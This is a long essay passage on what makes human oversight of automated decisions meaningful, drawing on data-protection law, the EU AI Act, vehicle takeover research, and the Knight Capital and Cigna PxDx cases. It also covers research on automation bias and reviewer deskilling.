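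### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and work out what an overseer would need to achieve it. She must be able to make a relevant difference (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), be able to choose an action and carry it out (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). They treat each condition as necessary and the four together as sufficient, and they use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms.

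The causal power an overseer needs depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while a university admissions officer may need only the freedom to disregard a ranking. A "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work or a reporting channel that nobody monitors, is not enough in either case. Overseers need only enough knowledge for their purpose. Self-control can fail because a person is drunk or exhausted, or because the job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, as might happen to someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving cars. In the second case, whoever designed the job is at fault. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) follows this up by applying the four conditions to job design, and recommends stimulating tasks and a role that the overseer can identify with.

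Wagner's list does not cover whether the overseer has fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He may have plenty of time, good training and full information, and he regularly uses his authority, which would count in his favour under Wagner's final criterion. Ordinary conflicts of interest can also undermine oversight. A manager who has to both recruit the best candidates and watch for unfairness may find that correcting the unfairness means interviewing people who look weaker on paper.

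For Sterz and colleagues, time affects two of the conditions without being one itself. An overseer with a few seconds to react to a warning may not understand it, and one whose override button works only for an instant has no causal power. They treat accountability as something that can help or hinder oversight. An overseer who expects to explain herself may pay closer attention. But if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may agree with it even when she should not.

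They also argue that the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. People's own sense of responsibility seems to fit this. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash when they had no meaningful choice. But the equation is too simple as philosophy, because it makes the power to change things a requirement of moral responsibility, and Frankfurt meant his neuroscientist example to refute that requirement. Someone who agrees with Frankfurt can reject the equation and still keep all four conditions, because an overseer who cannot change anything is useless whether or not she is responsible.

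The greater difficulty for lawmakers is that human oversight can be more or less effective, while a court must decide either that a right applies or that it does not. Sterz and colleagues accept that one overseer can be more effective than another and that different settings require different levels of effectiveness, but they leave open how much is enough.

### The threshold in data protection law

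Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, put their case and contest the result.

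Whether the article applies then depends on the word "solely". The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data-protection authorities, saw that an organisation could add an employee to the process and claim that the article no longer applied. Its 2017 guidelines, which Wagner quotes, therefore require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the available input and output data. An untrained employee who can override the system fails this test, as does an expert whose manager forbids overrides.

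The Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a separate package on data and cybersecurity rules. The law firm Freshfields expected agreement on the package in the first half of 2027.

In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Data Protection Act 2018 now has the same test for the police and other law-enforcement bodies, in its provisions on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018).

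The consequences of failing the test became milder at the same time. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards, which applies only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026. An organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and arrange human intervention if they want it. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that stricter rules remain for special category data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, has described the new arrangement as "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

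The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026 and, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, took comments until 29 May. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the previous guidance will be withdrawn once the new version is final. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the regulator's position for employers is that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the authority to change it. A complaints officer's power to reverse a refusal afterwards therefore does not make it a human decision. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which is unsurprising because the statute does not define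 "meaningful".

California's test is more explicit. Under rules on automated decision-making technology that the state's privacy agency finalised in September 2025, a reviewer must interpret the output, weigh it against other information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If reviewers meet all these requirements, the technology falls outside the rules, and consumers do not get the notices, opt-outs and explanations the rules would otherwise provide. The agency gave businesses that already used the technology for significant decisions, including lending, until 1 January 2027 to comply.

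### The trouble with a threshold

Under all these laws, a person has a set of special rights only when the decision lacks meaningful human involvement. An organisation that finds those rights inconvenient can try to avoid them as cheaply as possible by hiring someone to press a button. Wagner made this objection to the GDPR, whose rights to an explanation he took to apply only to automated decisions. This kind of review may even leave people worse off than open automation would, because they lose the protections and get nothing from the reviewer.

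Robodebt was the Australian government's scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of social security. From 2016 it compared people's benefit records with their annual tax assessments, often miscalculated what they owed, and left them to prove that the debt was wrong. According to *Accountable AI* (Constantino, 2025), the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in November 2019, and the government had to return the money. Officials had relied on the system without anyone checking its results. If the government had paid a clerk to confirm each debt after glancing at the figure on a screen, it could have argued under a rule like Article 22 that these were human decisions, even though the clerk would not have corrected any of the errors.

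That argument should fail the test of authority and competence, but the test is hard to enforce because the organisation holds the evidence. Someone who receives a letter signed by an employee cannot tell whether the employee spent twenty minutes on the file or four seconds. The organisation is also the first to decide whether its own process counts as automated, and it has an interest in the answer. The EU's Court of Justice limited one way of avoiding Article 22 in its SCHUFA judgment, which concerned credit scores that lenders rely on heavily, but a court can act only once somebody has brought a case.

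Even an organisation that applied the test in good faith would have to choose a cutoff. Four minutes per file might be enough and three might not, and that one-minute difference would determine whether the applicant had all of the rights at stake or none of them.

Wagner would keep the legal distinction between automated and human decisions, but extend the rules for full automation to quasi-automation. Employers could then either give their reviewers enough time, training and information, or admit that the system decides and accept those rules. This weakens the incentive to use token reviewers, since they would no longer exempt employers from the rules. But regulators would have to identify quasi-automation from outside, using criteria that have no thresholds.

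### What the EU AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for the uses it classes as high-risk, and involving a person in the decision does not by itself remove the deployer's duties. For example, deployers must tell people when they use such a system on them, even if the system only assists in making the decision, so a bank cannot avoid this duty by adding a clerk to the process.

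Under the current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer must supply the system in such a way that overseers can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and failures;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking;
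- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate.

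Article 14 mainly tells developers how to build a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Constantino reports that some people read Article 14 as binding developers alone, but argues that the developers' and deployers' duties depend on each other. He seems right, because an override button is useless to a clerk whose manager forbids her to press it, and permission to override is little help if the software shows her only a number.

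Sterz and colleagues compared the article with their four conditions, using the text Parliament approved in 2024. The ability to override and stop the system provides causal power, and the requirements about understanding and interpretation provide knowledge. They found little about intentions, since the Act regulates only what people do. They also noticed that the list mentions the system's output but not its input. In the bakery example, the only problem is that the input leaves out the hotel contract.

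The list also omits time, the first of Wagner's criteria, although a generous reading of "support" in Article 26 might include it. People who are aware of automation bias may still fail to resist it. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly achieves what people expect of oversight. Among other things, they note that it has no provisions on oversight by organisations rather than individuals, or on how long oversight should last.

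None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, which include employment, education and credit assessment according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it softened a related duty. Organisations that provide or use AI must now support their staff's understanding of it, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

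The transitional rules may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. Because one copy is enough to qualify, a developer that sells a lending model to one bank in November 2027 can keep selling it to others for years, and neither the developer nor the banks need to comply with Articles 14 and 26 unless the design changes significantly. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

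### Matching involvement to impact

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires more human involvement in decisions with greater potential impact. It covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so a department cannot avoid the directive by adding a token reviewer. The department completes a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels, based on how seriously its decisions could affect people's rights, health or economic interests, how long the effects would last and how easily they could be reversed. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but at the two upper levels people must take part at defined points in the process and a person must make the final decision.

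An official who does not have to approve ten thousand address changes has more time for the hundred cases in which someone might lose their home. Not requiring approval for routine decisions also avoids pretending that a person has considered them when nobody has.

The directive's scale also has weaknesses. Departments assess their own systems, and the questionnaire can underrate a system that makes a great many small decisions. At the upper levels, the person who "makes the final decision" may still do so in 12 seconds with only a score to go on. The scale can determine when a decision needs a person, but judging whether that person's involvement is meaningful takes something like Wagner's criteria or the conditions of Sterz and colleagues. The directive covers only the federal government, so a private bank could adopt the method but would not have to.

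If the bakery had applied to a government loan scheme under such a directive, the system's level would have depended largely on whether its decisions could be reversed. A refused applicant can usually apply again, which suggests one of the lower levels, but a later approval would not bring back a lost hotel contract. Because the questionnaire rates the system as a whole, it would probably not account for this loss, so the owner would need some way of telling a person about it.

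### The clerk and the score of 43

Suppose the bank's clerk handles 90 applications in a seven-hour day, which gives her under five minutes for each. She is trained in the software but not in lending. Her screen shows the applicant's name, the score and a button to confirm the result. If she overrides a score, she must write a justification, and her name is attached to the decision if the loan goes bad. In a year of 220 working days, she handles 19,800 scores and overrides eleven.

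By Wagner's criteria this is quasi-automation. Five minutes is long enough to read a file, but not to call an owner and check a contract with a hotel. She is not qualified to second-guess the model, has little support if she tries, has to keep up with its queue and lacks most of the relevant information. Her override rate could reflect an excellent model, but if the model got even one score in a hundred wrong, it made 198 mistakes that year and she corrected at most eleven. Liability is the only criterion that counts against calling this quasi-automation, because a bad loan might hurt her career but nobody is likely to sue her for it.

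The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues lead to the same verdict for more specific reasons. She has causal power, because her override works, and, boredom aside, she has self-control. But she lacks the necessary knowledge, which alone makes her oversight ineffective. Her intentions are also doubtful, through no fault of her own. The bank has given her reason to fear approving a bad loan but not refusing a good one, so she is likely to guard only against the risk to the bank.

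She would also fail the legal tests. The Working Party wanted authority, competence and attention to the available data, and she has only the authority. California would require her to analyse other relevant information, and she has none. The UK statute is vaguer, but spending five minutes looking at a number does not seem like meaningful involvement in any ordinary sense.

UK law treats the loan refusal as a decision made by the bank's software alone, so the owner can make representations about the hotel contract, ask for a person to intervene, and contest the result. The person who intervenes needs to be someone other than the clerk who has only a single number to go on, or the bank will just repeat the refusal. Data protection law protects people, not companies, so the owner has these rights if she trades in her own name. If the bakery is a limited company, she may have them only if the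 bank also scored her personally. The EU's AI Act has a similar limit, since its high-risk category for credit covers assessments of natural persons.

The bank could make the clerk's involvement meaningful without changing the model. It could train her in lending, cut her load to 30 files a day, show her what went into each score, let her telephone applicants, and ask her for a one-line reason whether she confirms or overrides the result. She would then have 14 minutes for the bakery's application and might well hear about the hotel. If she still refused the loan, the decision would be her own and no longer automated. The bakery's owner would then have had a hearing from someone able to consider her case, but she would lose her right to contest the refusal under the UK's new articles.

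## When decisions come too fast or too many for people to intervene

Training and better information would help the bank's clerk only if she had time to use them. She might not, either because the harm becomes permanent before anyone can react or because more decisions arrive than the staff can read, even if each of them could wait. Hiring more people helps with the volume but rarely allows a faster reaction, since ten drivers cannot take over a car any faster than one.

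### The time available to intervene

A person can prevent a harm only if:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm cannot be undone*

The AI agent refused the bakery owner a loan within four minutes, but the harm became permanent only when the hotel gave up on her and found another supplier, which might have taken three weeks. An employee who noticed the refusal could have spent an hour on the phone with her and still saved the contract. On a motorway or a stock exchange, harm can become permanent within seconds.

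### Taking back control of a car

Some cars drive themselves until they meet a situation they cannot handle, then signal the driver to take over. Engineers call the warning period the time budget. For a safe handover, Liang, Calvert and van Lint's *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) requires the time budget to exceed the takeover time plus a safety buffer. Takeover time runs from the warning to the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or pedals, so it covers noticing, understanding and deciding. The safety buffer is the time the driver needs after that to brake or change lanes.

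*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites an analysis of 520 cases in which drivers needed an average of 2.72 seconds to take over control from the vehicle, although the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A minority of drivers take far longer than the rest, so a time budget based on the average would be too short for some of them.

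These figures are much lower than Wagner's ten seconds for basic control and the 30 to 40 seconds he cites for adequate control, probably because the researchers were measuring different things. A driver can touch the brake before working out what the lorry behind is doing.

Liang and colleagues put 57 people in a driving simulator at 100 km/h and gave them a memory task. Three beeps then warned them of a crash seven seconds ahead. Each person took over nine times, with varying levels of traffic and memory task difficulty. In heavier traffic, they braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. Harder memory tasks also brought them closer to a collision and made them feel more at risk, but they did not ask for significantly more time. Drivers may therefore be poor judges of how much warning they need.

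The drivers did best when they had five or six seconds left after their first reaction. That plus the average takeover time makes a time budget of about eight seconds. Experiments often use seven, and Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten. Ten seconds leaves enough time after the first reaction for someone who reacts in the average time, but not for someone who takes six seconds to react. It is also far less than Wagner's 30 to 40 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h covers about a kilometre.

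A developer cannot solve this by warning drivers much earlier alone. In their review, Liang and colleagues found that outcomes get worse when the time budget is unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may take an early warning for a false alarm. They suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. The exact numbers are uncertain, since most of this research uses simulators, and takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers averaged only 1.14 seconds. But the developer chooses the time budget, and a driver who needs eight seconds and gets five has no real control over the outcome.

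### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software made millions of unwanted trades in 45 minutes, costing the company more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, investigated and published its findings in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

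In 2012 Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, still contained a function called Power Peg that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order, without testing whether the function still worked. In late July 2012 the firm installed new software that reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

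From about 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9.30, customers' orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server, and it kept trading long after filling them. The router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

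Senior staff noticed when the market opened that a large position was building in an internal account. But the account combined positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring tool sent no alerts, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The router kept trading while technology staff looked for the fault. During the search, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

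Knight's staff noticed the problem quickly but took far too long to understand it, and the firm lost about $10 million for each minute that the router ran. They could have limited the damage by disconnecting the router first and diagnosing the fault afterwards. The SEC criticised Knight for not giving them clear guidance on when to do this. Such a rule removes diagnosis from the time needed to intervene, and in a complicated system diagnosis may well be the slowest step.

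Knight also had almost an hour and a half before the market opened. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation or a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the failure. It found that the firm had broken a rule requiring brokers to have reasonable controls on their access to the market. To reach that finding, the SEC needed to show only that Knight should have prepared better, not that anyone could have outpaced the router at 9.31.

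### Halts, limits and delays

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated that morning. Those positions reached about $6.65 billion because Knight had never connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. A preset limit is useful against a fast system only if software enforces it. People can then choose the limit beforehand, when they have time to think.

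An automatic halt stops a system when a measure such as price moves too far. One such halt operated during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points and, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the market briefly lost $1 trillion in value. The trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives a timeline based on the official report. Between 2.32 and 2.45 pm, a fund manager's algorithm sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts, a type of share-index future. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, the exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat, buyers came back and prices began to recover, even though the algorithm went on selling until 2.51.

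The five-second pause in futures trading let traders submit new orders, which the exchange could match with the sell orders already waiting, according to FIA, the futures industry's trade association. The pause therefore protected the market even though nobody can work out in five seconds why a market is collapsing. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after major news. The pause covered only the futures, while a separate shortage of buyers hit individual stocks. The SEC later worked with the exchanges to limit how far the price of a single stock could move before trading in it paused.

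Another approach is to give people more time before the harm becomes permanent. The bank could hold each refusal overnight before sending it. It could also keep refused applications open for a month, so that the bakery's owner could add the hotel contract without starting again. Cars allow less delay, but a car that slows down while it warns the driver gives the driver a few more seconds. Extra time is useful only if someone has the capacity to use it. If nobody at the bank reads the held refusals, applicants just wait longer for the same answer.

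### Thirty-six seconds a file

Suppose a bank makes 6,000 loan decisions a day and has ten reviewers, each with six hours a day for files. Together they have 3,600 minutes. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, they can review 300 files, or 5 per cent of the total. If the bank tells them to review every file, they have 36 seconds for each.

Reviewing all 6,000 files properly would take 200 reviewers. Holding the decisions until someone is free would not help, because the ten reviewers would fall another 5,700 files behind every day. Even 36 seconds per file is a generous estimate, since it assumes a reviewer pays as much attention to her 600th file of the day as to her first. That is enough time to check that a name matches an account, but not to phone a bakery about its hotel contract.

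AI agents are likely to make this imbalance worse. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) points out that organisations designed their meetings, sign-offs and audits around the speed at which people work. Agents can produce far more than these procedures can handle, and an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has assigned someone that responsibility.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

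Reviewers at the American health insurer Cigna appear to have had much less than 36 seconds. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on a list of those that justify a particular test or treatment. If the diagnosis is not listed, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor for refusal. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

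The news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, examined internal Cigna records and found that the company's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that average speed. Former employees said that doctors signed off refusals in batches without opening patients' files, and one said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

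Cigna worked this way mainly to save money. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, with checks by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying small claims was cheaper than refusing them until PxDx lowered the cost of refusal. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that the change would lead it to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna would have paid many of these claims if it had needed to review them properly, so the shortcut itself created part of the doctors' workload.

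Cigna replied that it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that nobody went without care because patients had already received them. It said that it automatically paid 94 per cent of the claims that went through the system, that doctors could resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, and that most patients faced no extra costs. It also said that the software only matched codes and used no algorithms or AI, and that its medical directors had no incentive to refuse claims. When ProPublica asked whether doctors could reject claims without examining them, the company called that description "incorrect" but declined to give details.

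Much of Cigna's reply concerns how serious the refusals were, and refusing a $350 blood test is certainly less serious than refusing an operation. But Cigna did not give its own figure for how long its doctors spent on a claim, and 1.2 seconds is too short for a medical judgement, whether or not code matching counts as an algorithm. If Cigna paid 94 per cent of claims in those two months too, about 5 million claims went through the system, and examining them all would have wasted doctors' time. Only the 300,000 refusals needed a doctor, and two minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours.

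Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only about 5 per cent to do so. One who did, a doctor, won a ruling from an outside reviewer seven months after his blood test. Appeals were more common in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people on the government's health insurance scheme. According to a congressional letter that ProPublica reported, patients in these plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and about 80 per cent of the refusals they appealed were overturned. These were different kinds of decision, so the figures do not show how many PxDx refusals were wrong, but they suggest that the lack of an appeal is weak evidence that a refusal was right.

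Some policyholders sued Cigna. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated the system. The judge rejected that argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He read the promise to mean more than letting an algorithm decide while a medical director "pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim could not even oversee the algorithm.

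At this stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. The judge also dismissed the complaints about PxDx from three of the plaintiffs, because the evidence showed that their claims had never gone through it. Both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, and the court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

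### Choosing which files to read

The bank's ten reviewers can read only 300 files properly, so the bank has to decide which 300. Suppose that 60 of the day's 6,000 decisions are wrong and that a proper review always catches the mistake. A random sample of 300 files would catch three mistakes on an average day. But mistakes are rarely spread evenly. If 40 of the 60 are among the 600 applications that scored within ten points of the cut-off, reviewing 300 of those at random would catch about 20. The bakery, which scored 43 when the cut-off was 50, would have an even chance of a proper review.

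Sampling by risk finds mistakes only where the bank already expects them. The bank could instead review 250 borderline files and pick the other 50 at random from the remaining 5,400. It would then catch about 17 borderline mistakes a day instead of 20, and the random files would turn up roughly one more a week. The bank would correct fewer individual decisions overall, but one of the random files might reveal a fault that nobody had thought to look for, such as a model that gives confident low scores to every firm that has recently changed its name.

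Sampling leaves 5,700 decisions a day unreviewed by a person. The bank should treat those as automated decisions, so that applicants keep their rights under UK law, rather than spend 36 seconds on each file and claim that a person made every decision. The bank could also let software approve loans on its own but not refuse them. If a quarter of the decisions were refusals, the same ten reviewers could properly examine one refusal in five.

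### When waiting does harm

Slowing a system down can also hurt people. If a child runs into the road, a car has to brake immediately. If it asked the driver's permission first, at 50 km/h it would travel about 38 metres in the 2.72 seconds that drivers take on average to respond to a takeover request. One of Dykstra's examples from cyber defence is an AI agent that can quarantine computers, revoke passwords and block network traffic. If it had to wait for an operator to approve each step, an intruder could reach more machines.

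People can't approve every action when decisions come too fast or in too great a number, but they can exercise control earlier or later. The head of security could decide in advance that a software agent may isolate any office laptop for 15 minutes, but must ask a person before it isolates a payroll server or wipes a disk. An employee would then lose 15 minutes to a false alarm, while the company may be unable to recover a wiped disk. Dykstra likewise recommends designing such systems so that people can still intervene. Automatic emergency braking is harder because nobody can undo a sudden stop, and a needless one may cause a rear-end collision. The developer has to decide beforehand how strong the evidence of danger must be before the car brakes, and should be able to justify that choice.

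Cigna also defended PxDx by saying it helped the company pay doctors faster. That is a good reason to approve claims automatically, but not to refuse them in 1.2 seconds. The patient had already had the test, so waiting another week for a doctor to read the file would have done little harm.

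## When human approval becomes a habit

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may stop checking a system that is nearly always right. If the bank cut its clerk's load to 30 files a day, she might read each one closely for a week, find nothing wrong, and return to her old speed by the end of the month. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of problem as an irony of automation: the more a machine can do, the less prepared its human supervisor is when it fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

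### How a reliable system weakens its reviewer

People often miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are prone to the same effect.

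Boredom seems to be a large part of the reason. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls more than a thousand times, and regularly asked them whether their minds had been on the task. People given a T in a tenth of the displays missed it more often than people given one in half of them, and in most of the analyses mind wandering explained most of the difference. Reading loan files is more interesting than looking for letters, but a run of files without a mistake can be just as dull. If the bank's model is wrong once in a hundred cases, a clerk who handles 90 files a day will see fewer than one mistake a day on average.

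She can also see the model's answer, which makes automation bias possible. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds with help from an AI system. They told the physicians that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in tests, then made it worse in stages until it got all of the last ten recordings wrong. The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 to 58 per cent. At the end they were still overruling more than half of the system's answers, but afterwards only six mentioned, without being asked directly, that it had become less reliable.

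Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the system's. These unaided answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but the physicians then abandoned enough correct ones that their final answers were less accurate. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the system, so some may have noticed the disagreement and blamed themselves.

Automation bias is often weaker than this. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. In another 29, they corrected their own mistake after receiving correct advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the strong evidence for automation bias came from paid online workers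 doing tasks that meant little to them, and that the effect was far weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real work.

The evidence that reviewers lose their skills is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Norway that followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of patients before and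 27.2 per cent after, a difference small enough to be chance. The trial had too few doctors to rule out a modest loss of skill, but it found no drop as large as the Polish one.

### Pressure and ignorance

A reviewer who approves everything may see problems but feel unable to act on them, or may not know that anything is wrong. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, call the first case externally induced acceptance. Someone else has set the goals and working conditions, and the consequences for the user of refusing to rely on the system would be too serious. In the second case, acceptance through ignorance, the user does not understand what the system can do or how it decides, and would not rely on it in the same way if she did. They include automation bias in this second category.

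Their example is a public employee who uses software to rank job applicants. She is under pressure because her managers encourage her to use it for every vacancy and leave her no time to do otherwise. They have also trained her badly, so she acts in ignorance of the fact that the software is unsuitable for some posts.

Ignorance and pressure both undermine accountability, but in different ways. If a rejected applicant asks the ignorant employee for her reasons, she can honestly reply that the ranking seemed the fairest and most accurate method available. Nobody should accept that answer, because the ranking was unsuitable for the post. The employee under pressure could give a better account, but it would mostly concern her managers' decisions about time and training, and the applicant may have no right to question them.

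Both kinds of acceptance appear in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files. Users' failure to review the agent's actions contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the file contains.

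The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. The bank's clerk faces the same obstacle, because she has to write a justification only when she overrides the system. She may also find a refusal harder to doubt than an approval. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, education experts reviewed student work that came with a deliberately wrong mark. When the mark was too harsh, the experts' corrected mark was 22 per cent further from the right one if the original was labelled as coming from AI rather than from a person. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

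### The European Commission's experiment

Explaining a system's faults to reviewers should help if they don't know about them, but it may do little about the pressure reviewers face. The European Commission's research centre tested this with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*) showed each professional 12 pairs of applicants and asked whom they would hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well or repaid a lot.

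A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate, but that group followed its advice as often as the second group followed the fair system's.

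Gaudeul and colleagues see this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, combined with a habit of taking the advice that suited the professionals. They do not call it automation bias, because the professionals often went against the system. Even when it rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The advice still changed the outcome. Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women, but that preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into a preference for men with the generic one.

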